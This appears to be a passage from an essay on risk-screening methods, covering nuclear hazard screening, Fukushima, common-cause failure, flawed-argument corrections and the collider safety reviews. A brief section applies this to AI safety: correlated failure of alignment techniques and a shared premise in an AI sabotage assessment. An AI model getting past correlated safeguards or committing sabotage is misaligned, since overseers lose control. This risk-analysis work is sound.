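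Under EPA's Superfund guidance, the assessor keeps a catastrophic pathway however improbable it is, whereas the Yucca Mountain repository rule excludes events below a probability cut-off. A reasonable argument for the repository rule is that opponents of a licence can always propose a rarer and worse event, and the hearing has to end at some point. But a cut-off based on probability alone is safe only if it is low enough that even the worst outcome, multiplied by that probability, adds little to the total risk. The volcanic result suggests that the Yucca Mountain cut-off was not clearly low enough.

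### External hazards at reactors

Reactor designers originally had no written rule for dismissing an accident. According to NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a committee led by the physicist Edward Teller in the late 1940s asked each reactor's planner to imagine the worst possible accident, then tried to think of a worse one that was still plausible. In 1959 Clifford Beck, a member of the regulatory staff, wrote that it was "inherently impossible to give an objective definition" of a credible accident.

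Engineers later turned to probabilistic risk assessment, which combines event trees and fault trees for a whole plant. Its main result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that overheat and severely damage the fuel. Two American engineering societies publish the standard for these assessments. The current edition is from 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society (ANS), but NRC endorses the 2009 edition in its Regulatory Guide 1.200. In August 2025, NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)* listed the guide's third revision, from December 2020, as the latest.

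Analysts begin with a long catalogue of external hazards, such as floods, aircraft crashes and explosions at nearby factories. The method in EPRI's *Screening and Prioritization*, from the American power industry's research institute, starts with at least 68. Under the 2009 standard, the analyst can dismiss a hazard without calculating anything if it meets one of the following conditions:

- it can do no more damage than events the plant can already withstand;
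- it is much rarer than another hazard and no worse in its effects;
- it cannot occur close enough to the plant to matter;
- the analyst already counts it under another heading;
- it develops so slowly that the staff will have time to remove the threat or respond to it.

In *Screening of External Hazards in Belgium*, Golovchuk and Van Opstal used similar grounds, including severity, speed and distance, to screen hazards at the two Belgian nuclear sites. These grounds are sensible for direct pathways but less reliable for indirect ones. In the earlier dam example, the water also rises slowly enough to give the operators plenty of time to open the gates, but they can't do so because the storm has cut the power and kept the technician away.

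When these conditions don't settle the matter, the analyst needs a numerical test. NRC recognises two, apart from the criteria in its manual for licence reviewers. A hazard passes the first if its design-basis event has a mean frequency below one in 100,000 per year and less than a one in ten chance of leading to core damage. It passes the second if its total contribution to the core damage frequency is below one in a million per year. The thresholds are consistent, since 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁶.

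The analysis behind either figure must be "demonstrably conservative". Analysts should also walk through the plant to confirm their assumptions, because a drawing may show a flood door that someone has propped open for years.

The NRC wants a lower threshold for plants that are much safer to begin with. If an older plant has a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per year, a hazard that contributes one in a million is 1% of the total. The same hazard would double the risk at a new plant with a total of one in a million. Sandia National Laboratories reproduces a stricter staff position that applicants for new plants should not use the standard's screening criteria at all.

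Other countries use different screening criteria, and the OECD found a wide variety in use. GE Vernova acknowledged in a British filing for its BWRX-300 reactor that it had screened out some hazards based on their probability, including fragments from a broken turbine and dropped loads, and that this fell short of British requirements.

In its March 2026 guide, the NRC tells designers to start with a blank sheet of paper when they look for events that could start an accident in a new design, because people with a list tend to ask which of its events apply and forget to ask which are missing. Designers should compare their results with existing lists only afterwards. If they screen out an event, they should give a technical basis that allows for uncertainties in design and operation, and someone independent should review the search.

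Regulators can also test a screening rule on cases where they already know the answer. When the NRC wrote a set of quick questions for setting aside minor inspection findings, the staff tried them on events from 1996 to make sure they would not screen out a problem of proven importance. Separate analysis had already found 14 events that year with a chance of core damage above one in a million. This check takes little effort, but it only works in a field that has kept a record of its near misses.

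### Bounding estimates

A bounding estimate is a deliberately pessimistic calculation showing that a risk cannot exceed a stated value. It suits dismissals because the analyst doesn't need to know the true risk, only that it lies below the threshold. If a hazard occurs with frequency *f* and then causes a disaster with conditional probability *p*, the risk satisfies

*f* × *p* ≤ *f*(max) × *p*(max),

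provided that neither maximum is too low.

At the dam, an engineer could set both probabilities to one by assuming that every severe storm cuts the power and that the generator never starts. The engineer then does not need to find out whether the storm could cause both failures, because the calculation already assumes that it does. If the result is still below the threshold, the engineer can dismiss the pathway with very little data.

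A result above the threshold is much weaker evidence than one below it, since pessimistic assumptions may account for the entire excess. For this reason, if an upper limit on exposure based on a site's highest concentration looks worrying, EPA advises assessors to redo the estimate with more probable conditions. The Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* lists drawbacks of too much pessimism in a final safety case, including a longer and more expensive document and problems that similar plants don't seem to have.

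Fiely and colleagues, who work for the reactor builder Westinghouse, show how bounding works near the threshold. They assume that a meteorite damages the core whenever it produces winds of 100 miles per hour at the plant, although modern plants can probably withstand more. Adding up objects of all sizes, they get a core damage frequency of about 6 in 100 million per year. Assessors can dismiss this risk for an older plant because it is far below one in a million. Although meteorites are no more likely to hit a new plant, assessors cannot dismiss the risk there, because Fiely and colleagues put the threshold for new plants at one in 100 million.

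One assumption in their sum is not pessimistic. They count an object more than 1.5 kilometres wide as a threat only if it lands within 1,350 kilometres of the plant, though they concede that such an impact would have effects across the planet. If every such impact counted as a threat to the plant, the figure for objects of this size would rise from 8 in a billion to 7 in 10 million per year, more than ten times the figure for all other sizes combined.

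Their solar flare example has a similar weakness. A strong flare can cut off grid power by disturbing transmission lines, and they estimate that one occurs about twice a century. They multiply this by a conditional probability of core damage of about one in a million. For a still larger flare, which would also disable the plant's instruments, they use astronomers' records of sunspots. Those records show no region in 400 years that could have produced one, which gives a frequency of

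(0 + 0.5) ÷ 400 = 1.25 × 10⁻³ per year.

But they again set the conditional probability at one in a million, without explaining why losing the instruments would not increase it. If that loss made core damage ten times more likely, the larger flare alone would exceed the new plant's threshold.

Fiely and colleagues consider this effort wasteful for hazards whose analysis would not help designers. They propose setting the threshold at 1% of the plant's risk from all hazards, which for Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor is about 2 in 100 million per year. They also propose leaving out events so destructive that the reactor would hardly add to the damage. The second proposal seems reasonable for a reactor regulator, but it is a decision about scope rather than a dismissal.

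### Fire and the Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full probabilistic assessment of nuclear power plants. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it for the US government. His team analysed one reactor at Surry in Virginia and one at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They built detailed event trees for accidents such as pipe breaks and losses of power, but not for fires.

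On 22 March 1975, about seven months before the final report, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were looking for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. A candle they held to a gap set fire to the foam sealing it. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and the operators kept its fuel covered with water using pumps meant for other purposes.

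An engineer can multiply the small failure probabilities of a plant's cooling systems only if the failures are independent. At Browns Ferry, cables for separate systems ran close together, so the fire was a common cause of their failure. A diagram of which pump needs which cable does not reveal this unless it also shows where the cables run.

Before publishing, Rasmussen's team roughly estimated from the Browns Ferry fire that fires would cause about one core melt per 100,000 reactor-years, a fifth of the total from everything else they had analysed. They treated this as too small to change their conclusions.

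A committee chaired by physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the Reactor Safety Study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In its 1978 report, the committee was not convinced that fires and earthquakes contributed negligibly to the risk, and it found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The committee accepted that no set of event trees can be complete, but it expected analysts to give reasonable assurance that what they left out contributed little to the risk, and they had not done so for fire. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979.

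NRC's 1990 study of five plants included Surry and Peach Bottom again. At Surry, the core damage frequency from fire was a little over a quarter of that from failures inside the plant's own systems. At Peach Bottom, it was about 2 in 100,000 per year, more than four times that from all those other failures combined. NRC then had every American plant examine its external hazards, and many found that fire was among their largest risks. Fire still matters at newer plants such as the AP1000, where Fiely and colleagues' figures put it at about a third of the total, more than all internal failures other than flooding combined.

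Rasmussen's team had not set a screening rule for fire in advance, so no rule failed in 1975. They decided that a fifth was small after they saw the number. Their rough estimate was ten times the later threshold of one in a million per year, so they could not have dismissed fire under that rule.

Under the NRC's 2020 guide, analysts assess fire by location, dividing the whole plant into areas and identifying the cables that run through each. They must assume that a temporary ignition source could start a fire in any area, regardless of administrative controls. If they dismiss an area because its calculated risk is low, they still add that risk to the plant's total and look at the area again when they study fires that spread.

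### The tsunami at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) originally designed its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height of a wave that reached a nearby port in 1960. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for calculating tsunami heights, which TEPCO used to raise the figure to 5.7 metres and later to 6.1. The four oldest reactors stood on ground 10 metres above sea level.

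The Society's method implicitly screened out places with no large earthquake in recorded history. Analysts placed hypothetical earthquakes where large ones had been recorded, then varied their details to find the highest wave. They placed none on the deep trench off Fukushima because no great tsunami earthquake had been recorded there. In 1896, an earthquake farther north on the same trench had caused a tsunami that killed about 22,000 people.

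In July 2002, however, the Japanese government's earthquake research headquarters concluded that an earthquake like the one in 1896 could occur anywhere along the trench. It estimated the chance of one within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6% for any particular stretch. In 2008 TEPCO had a subsidiary calculate what would happen if the 1896 earthquake struck off Fukushima instead. In the calculation, the water reached as high as 15.7 metres at the site.

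TEPCO's engineers showed the result to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in its nuclear division. In July 2008 he decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question, which would take years, and to keep the existing design height in the meantime. TEPCO's managers regarded the calculation as hypothetical because no such earthquake was on record off Fukushima and the specialists disagreed. A separate calculation, for a tsunami in 869 that had left sand far inland, gave about 9 metres.

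TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site, and the water reached about 15 metres in places. The earthquake was much larger than the one TEPCO had modelled, so the close match in height was partly coincidence. The reactors shut down as intended when the ground shook, but the water flooded backup generators and electrical equipment, and three cores melted without power to cool them.

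In 2012, an independent commission of the Japanese parliament called the Fukushima Daiichi accident "man-made" and said that TEPCO and the regulators could and should have foreseen it. The commission found that both had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power. The International Atomic Energy Agency blamed a widespread belief in Japan that its nuclear plants were too safe for such an accident to happen.

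TEPCO's defenders can reasonably argue that the evidence was uncertain. The research headquarters had low confidence in its probabilities, and in 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence after finding the headquarters' forecast insufficiently reliable. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the remaining acquittals in 2025. But in a criminal trial the burden of proof is on prosecutors, whereas an assessor who wants to dismiss a tsunami has to show that the risk is small.

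TEPCO was far from showing this by the American criteria. A 6% chance over 30 years is about 1 in 500 per year. Even if TEPCO had thought the headquarters had only a 1% chance of being right, and that no such earthquake could happen otherwise, the frequency would have been 1 in 50,000 per year, twice the American limit for a hazard of this kind. The plant would also have needed at least a 90% chance of avoiding core damage if the water reached it, and the 2006 findings gave no reason to expect that.

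The rule and its application both failed at Fukushima. The Society's method treated a few centuries without a recorded earthquake as evidence that none would occur, but that record is too short for a plant that has to withstand very rare events. TEPCO then had a calculation that contradicted the method, but used the disagreement among specialists as a reason to wait. This was less excusable, because the disagreement was a reason to keep the pathway in the assessment. While the Society studied the matter, TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors and put a backup power supply on higher ground for far less than a sea wall would have cost.

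## Adding up small risks and allowing for a wrong argument

An engineer applies a screening rule to one pathway at a time, but a dam or reactor is exposed to all its pathways at once, and the argument behind any estimate could be wrong. A pathway can therefore meet the rule's criteria for dismissal and still matter. Before dismissing it, the engineer also has to add up the small risks and allow for a mistaken argument, which mostly takes simple addition and multiplication.

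### Forty negligible pathways

Suppose the dam's owner wants the chance of a catastrophic failure to be no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. The engineers find forty minor pathways, estimate each at one in a million a year, and dismiss every one because it is only a tenth of the target. The chance that at least one of them occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances:

P(at least one) ≤ 40 × 10⁻⁶ = 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

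Together, the pathways that the engineers called negligible could carry four times the risk that the owner was willing to accept.

The sum is an upper limit because it counts a year twice if two pathways occur in it. This hardly matters for rare events if they are independent, and for forty independent pathways the exact answer is 3.9999 × 10⁻⁵. If the pathways always occur together, perhaps because one landslide sets off all of them, the answer falls to one in a million. An engineer who wants to claim the lower figure has to show that the pathways coincide, but the sum is safe to use without knowing how they are linked.

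A threshold for each pathway needs a cap on the total risk as well. Without one, the permitted risk grows with the number of pathways listed, which depends partly on how finely the engineers divide them. A pathway with a chance of five in a million exceeds a threshold of one in a million. If the engineers split it into ten equally likely entries, according to which of ten gate motors jams first, each entry has a chance of one in two million and falls below the threshold. This can happen unintentionally, because careful analysts naturally produce longer lists of smaller items.

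If the owner reserves a tenth of the target for everything the engineers dismiss, the forty pathways can together contribute at most one in a million, or an average of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ each. The engineers could also add up the pathways from smallest to largest and stop dismissing them when the total reaches that limit. A percentage threshold, like a fixed one, can allow many small risks to add up to a large one. With a cut-off at 1% of a plant's risk, 68 hazards just below it could make up two thirds of that risk.

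### When one storm causes two failures

Adding is safe when nobody knows how events are linked, but multiplying is not. The dam's indirect pathway has four steps, and each probability after the first should be conditional on the steps before it:

- a severe storm arrives (0.01 a year);
- the grid fails (0.1);
- the backup generator fails (0.05);
- the water overtops the dam while the gates are stuck (0.02).

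Multiplied together, these give

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 10⁻⁶ per year.

The direct pathway is a flood too large for the open gates. If its chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, the storm pathway is only a tenth as likely, and a busy team might dismiss it.

But the 0.05 came from routine test starts, most of them on dry days. The generator stands in a low room beside the spillway, and a storm that brings down the power lines also puts water in that room. If the generator then fails half the time, the calculation becomes

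0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 10⁻⁵ per year.

The indirect pathway is now ten times more likely than before and exactly as likely as the direct one. The engineers had considered how the grid performs in a storm but not how the generator does.

The flooding matters even if they aren't sure it would happen. If they think there is a 20% chance that the room floods in this way, the generator's average failure probability is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14, and the pathway's chance nearly triples to 2.8 in a million. A bounding estimate doesn't justify dismissing the pathway either. Setting the grid and generator probabilities to one gives 0.01 × 0.02, or 2 in 10,000 a year, which is twenty times the direct risk. Someone has to inspect the generator room before they can dismiss the pathway.

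Spain's Tous Dam failed in 1982 in a storm that dropped 22 inches of rain in 24 hours, about as much as the area normally gets in a year. According to the case history *Tous Dam (Spain, 1982)*, the grid lost power early in the storm, which disabled the spillway gates, and the reservoir rose about three feet over the crest. The case history attributes the failure largely to a spillway that was too small for such a flood. The direct pathway (a flood too large for the spillway) and the indirect one (a power loss that disabled the gates) occurred on the same night, and each made the other worse.

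A record in ARIA, a French government database of industrial accidents, describes a milder case. During maintenance work at a dam, the lift gates were locked shut and the automatic float valve was out of use, so all the water had to leave through one central valve. Two sensors measured that valve's position, but both ran on a single power supply with no backup. When the outside power failed at half past midnight, the controller lost both sensors and could no longer regulate the reservoir. By the time the operator arrived, at about one o'clock, the water was 15 centimetres above its maximum level. An engineer who had multiplied the two sensors' failure rates would have underestimated the chance of losing both, because a single power cut could disable them together.

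The Bureau of Reclamation, which manages federal dams in the western United States, lists correlations and common-cause loading among the problems analysts most often meet when combining risks.

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards against harmful AI systems. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 10⁻¹⁰. If the techniques always fail in the same circumstances, the probability is 0.1, the same as with only one technique.

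Even a small overlap in the techniques' weaknesses can make the probability that they all fail much higher than the figure for independent failures. Suppose there is a one in a hundred chance of a condition that defeats all ten techniques, such as a sudden jump in the system's abilities. The probability that they all fail is then at least 0.01, a hundred million times the figure for independent failures. Adding an eleventh technique with the same weakness would not lower this minimum. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended with seven general ways such techniques might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the weaknesses are shared. Their analysis is theoretical, so they did not measure the overlap.

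### A premise that several estimates share

Common causes also occur in the reasoning behind the estimates. Suppose the engineers assess eight pathways, and in each case they assume that the operators will get two hours' warning of high water. Each pathway has a chance of 1 in 10,000 if the assumption holds and 1 in 100 if it fails, and there is a 5% chance that it fails. Averaged over both possibilities, each pathway has a chance of

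0.95 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.05 × 10⁻² = 5.95 × 10⁻⁴.

Each estimate rises about sixfold, and 84% of the new figure comes from the case where the warning doesn't arrive. Refining the 1 in 10,000 therefore wouldn't change the answer much. If *q* is the probability that the assumption fails, the original estimate rises by a factor of 1 + 99*q*. To show that the increase is below 10%, the engineers would need to show that *q* is no more than about 1 in 1,000.

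The expected total risk from the eight pathways is the same whether they share one assumption or each depends on a separate, equally doubtful one. But sharing an assumption makes it much more likely that all eight estimates are wrong together. If all eight depend on the two-hour warning, there is a 5% chance that every pathway is a hundred times more likely than the engineers thought, which would make the total risk about 8%. With eight separate assumptions, the chance that all of them fail together is about 4 in 100 billion.

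Eight low estimates from the same premise are therefore weaker evidence that the dam is safe than eight independent estimates would be. Checking the premise improves all eight estimates. METR found this kind of dependence in Anthropic's sabotage assessment, where the arguments about several pathways rely on one study of whether the model has harmful aims.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

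Every estimate also depends on the argument behind it being sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the argument is sound. Since the argument is either sound or unsound, there are only two ways for the catastrophe to occur:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

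By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X|A) × P(A), where the vertical bar means "given". The same step for the other term gives

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

An assessor who publishes a figure of one in a billion has estimated only P(X|A). Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, with one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and that even if it is flawed, there is only one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe. Then

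P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The result is a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Even an assessor who claims that a catastrophe is impossible only sets P(X|A) to zero and doesn't change the other term.

The correction could in principle lower an estimate, but when P(X|A) is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. It makes little difference to an estimate of 10% but can make a large difference to a list of dismissed pathways. If the dam's engineers estimated each of their forty minor pathways at one in a billion instead of one in a million, the total would seem far below the owner's target. With the allowances above, each pathway is back at about one in a million, and the total is again four times the target.

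Even careful arguments can be wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Studies of hospitals suggest that staff make dose errors in 1% to 2% of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on the calculation. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and copying.

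"Probing the Improbable" divides the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was at fault when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A calculation failed in 1999, when NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If theory, model and calculation each have a 99.9% chance of being good enough, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of failing.

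These rates are only a rough guide. Ord and colleagues accept that physicists may make fewer mistakes than researchers in more applied fields, and many mistakes do not change the conclusion. Counting every misprint as a flaw raises P(not A), but it should also lower P(X|not A), since few misprints conceal a catastrophic risk.

### The collider reviews

Physicists had to make arguments of this kind when people asked whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). One worry was that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing a third type of quark as well as the two found in ordinary nuclei. If strangelets exist, are stable and carry a negative charge, one might attract nuclei and convert them until it had consumed the planet.

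Brookhaven asked four physicists to review such scenarios. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), they concluded that theory "firmly excluded" a strangelet catastrophe and that observations also ruled it out. The observational evidence was that the Moon has survived billions of years of being hit by cosmic rays, fast particles from space that cause collisions like those planned at RHIC. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, made a similar argument from the rate at which stars explode and put the risk below 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten-year life.

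That sounds negligible, but the physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied it by the number of people on Earth:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths.

Under its most pessimistic assumptions, the Brookhaven team put the risk at no more than 1 in 100,000, or at most 60,000 expected deaths. Kent stressed that the true risk could well be zero. But someone who relies on a limit alone has to be willing to accept a risk of that size. Kent doubted that the US government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

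The leader of the CERN panel called this multiplication "absurd". The objection has some appeal, because the likeliest number of deaths is zero. Still, regulators routinely weigh a small chance of many deaths, and most people would consider losing everyone at once at least as bad as losing the same number separately. Kent compared the limits with a British standard for nuclear waste, which he read as rejecting more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing about five people. Scaled up to six billion people, that gives

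10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year,

far below either group's limit.

In its first draft, the Brookhaven team wrote that limits as high as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the team withdrew the phrase and relied on the theoretical argument. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent explained how good physicists could misjudge this. In everyday research, they can reasonably ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being right, but when the question is whether an experiment could end the world, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is too large to ignore.

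The Moon's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems. The Brookhaven limits are set at the risk where cosmic rays would, on average, have made one dangerous strangelet on the Moon. At that risk, the chance of getting none is e⁻¹, or about 37%, so the Moon could easily have survived. A limit with 95% confidence requires an expected number of about three, which makes it about three times higher.

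Kent made this point in a 2015 note that also corrects a factor of two in his original paper. The note appears to contain a new error. He multiplies the most pessimistic limit by e⁻¹ and gets 1 in 36,788, but the answer should be about 1 in 27,000 for the team's first draft or 1 in 270,000 for its revision. Neither the correction nor the apparent error changes his conclusion, but they show how easily mistakes get into even a paper about risk calculations.

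In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a more serious flaw. Observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so Earth's survival would look the same to us even if planets were regularly being destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and obtained a limit of one in a trillion per year.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised a different worry, because some speculative theories allow its collisions to create microscopic black holes. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), CERN's 2003 safety report had relied on these black holes evaporating through Hawking radiation. Nearly all physicists expect this evaporation, but no experiment has directly detected it.

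Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, gave much more weight to cosmic rays. They multiplied the rate at which sufficiently energetic cosmic rays reach the Earth by its surface area and its age in seconds:

5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10²² collisions.

The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two largest detectors, so the Earth has already experienced the equivalent of more than 100,000 LHC programmes.

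Ellis and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this comparison. A black hole produced by a cosmic ray would keep much of the ray's speed. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there could be slow enough to stay inside the Earth. The Earth would also stop a fast black hole that had an electric charge, but an uncharged one could pass through. The Earth's survival is therefore no evidence that a slow, stable and uncharged black hole would be harmless.

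In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) calculated how fast such a black hole would grow if Hawking radiation doesn't occur and the black hole loses its charge anyway. In the theories that allow these black holes, extra dimensions of space make gravity stronger at short distances, and the growth rate depends on how far this effect reaches. If it reaches less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to do any damage. If it reaches more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, which are burnt-out stars dense enough to stop them, but astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so every possible distance falls under at least one of the arguments.

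Giddings and Mangano also made pessimistic assumptions, with black holes growing at the fastest plausible rate in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. They gave no probability of disaster but concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee went further and called the safety report "proof", although, according to *The Black Hole Case*, the white dwarf argument depended on eight particular stars. Giddings and Mangano mention in a footnote that a different method gives one of the stars on their list a lower mass.

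*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. That may be a fair value for P(X|A). But if the argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, the overall risk can be that low only if P(X|not A) is below 10⁻³⁷, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that.

### What if the argument fails?

Ord and colleagues used their formula to work out what someone would have to believe to accept the LHC. They took 1,000 expected deaths as an illustrative limit. With 6.5 billion people at risk,

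P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1,000 ÷ (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed, the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument, P(X|not A), would have to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths under 1,000. "Probing the Improbable" considers this too bold to assume without further argument, and concludes that CERN's report should not be the last word. With a limit of ten expected deaths, which is closer to what Kent thought people would accept, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.0015%.

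The obvious reply is that P(X|not A) is itself a guess, and Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" of its value. In their original example, with a published risk of one in a billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the answer depends heavily on this guess:

| P(X given not A) | P(X) | Increase over the published figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 times |
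| 1 in a million | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 times |
| 1 in a billion | 10⁻⁹ | none |

If an argument for safety is flawed, we are left with what we would have believed without it, not with evidence of danger. That earlier belief is sometimes very reassuring. The forum post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob's lottery ticket. Our calculation of his chances might be wrong because someone has fixed the draw, but we have no more reason to think they fixed it for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance of winning stays tiny, as in the last row of the table.

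A strangelet catastrophe is somewhere between these extremes. Even without the evidence from the Moon, a catastrophe would require strange matter to be stable, to exist in a negatively charged form, and to be something RHIC could make. Kent thought that if all three held, the remaining steps to disaster would be plausible. If each condition has a 1 in 10 chance, given the ones before it, P(X|not A) is about 1 in 1,000, and if each has a 1 in 100 chance, it is about 1 in a million. Reasonable people could defend either figure. The flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found also slightly favours the optimists, because the corrected argument gave a limit lower than the CERN group's.

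Someone who publishes a figure of one in a billion therefore still has to defend the claim that P(not A) × P(X|not A) is no larger than that, even though we can't use the formula to work out how dangerous a collider is. This standard doesn't rule out every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but with no known mechanism, refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out.

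### What a separate argument adds

The best way to improve on a guess about P(X|not A) is to have another argument in case the first one fails. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, a 2015 paper on how confidence passes through a safety case, calls two arguments "alternative" if each supports the conclusion without the other, and "complementary" if the conclusion needs both. Only alternative arguments protect against a mistake, since complementary ones add places where one can occur, as do the steps within a single argument. Ord and colleagues counted roughly 30 steps in the CERN group's argument about strangelets. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of containing one.

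With two alternative arguments, A₁ and A₂, either of which would practically exclude the catastrophe if sound, the risk is approximately

P(X) ≈ P(not A₁) × P(not A₂|not A₁) × P(X|neither is sound).

If all three factors are 1 in 1,000, the risk is one in a billion. But this product can go wrong in the same way as the dam calculation. If a mistake in one argument means that the other fails half the time, the middle factor is 0.5 and the risk rises 500-fold to 5 in 10 million. Kent warned of such a link in the safety arguments for RHIC, where the limits drawn from cosmic rays also depended on theory. If the theory were wrong, both arguments might fail.

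The two cosmic-ray arguments about strangelets complement each other better, because each relies on an assumption the other doesn't need. The argument from the Moon relies on an assumption about how fast a new strangelet would be moving, since a fast one might break up before it did any harm. The argument from exploding stars requires strangelets to last long enough to be drawn into a newly forming star.

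For black holes, the link between assumptions helps the safety argument. A black hole would lose its charge by a quantum process closely related to Hawking radiation. If the physics behind Hawking radiation is wrong, this process probably fails too, and the black holes stay charged. Cosmic rays would then have left large numbers of them inside the Earth and the Sun, with no visible effect. The dangerous case requires Hawking radiation to fail while the black hole still loses its charge, and Ellis and colleagues knew of no consistent theory in which that happens. The white dwarf argument also covers this case, and it relies mostly on how gravity and matter behave at distances where experiments have tested them.

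The people making the arguments were less independent. Mangano co-wrote both the white dwarf paper and CERN's safety report, and he and Giddings thank the report's other four authors for their help with the paper. CERN's report therefore provides little protection against a mistake that this group would tend to miss.

An assessor can look for such overlaps by writing down every reason for doubting each argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls these reasons "defeaters". A defeater can be evidence against the conclusion, a reason to doubt the supporting evidence, or a reason to doubt that this evidence supports the conclusion. If the same defeater appears under two arguments, the assessor shouldn't multiply the arguments' chances of failure as though the failures were independent.

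## What evidence supports a low estimate

Many doubts about an argument are doubts about its evidence. An assessor may have decades of records, an experiment, a test score or only the opinions of colleagues, and these differ widely in how low a probability they can support. Fifty years without an overflow at a dam is good evidence that the yearly chance of one is below 10%. But it hardly helps distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, because fifty years without an overflow are likely in either case.

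### The rule of three

A short calculation shows how much a clean record can establish. Suppose an event has the same probability *p* in every trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no events in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An analyst who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

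*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

The rule of three sets an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the probability of an event that has not occurred in *n* independent trials. If the true probability were higher, *n* trials would pass without the event less than one time in twenty. The rule slightly overstates the limit for short records. After ten trials it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

| Claim about each trial | Trials needed, with no events |
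|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| Below 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| Below 1 in a million | about 3 million |

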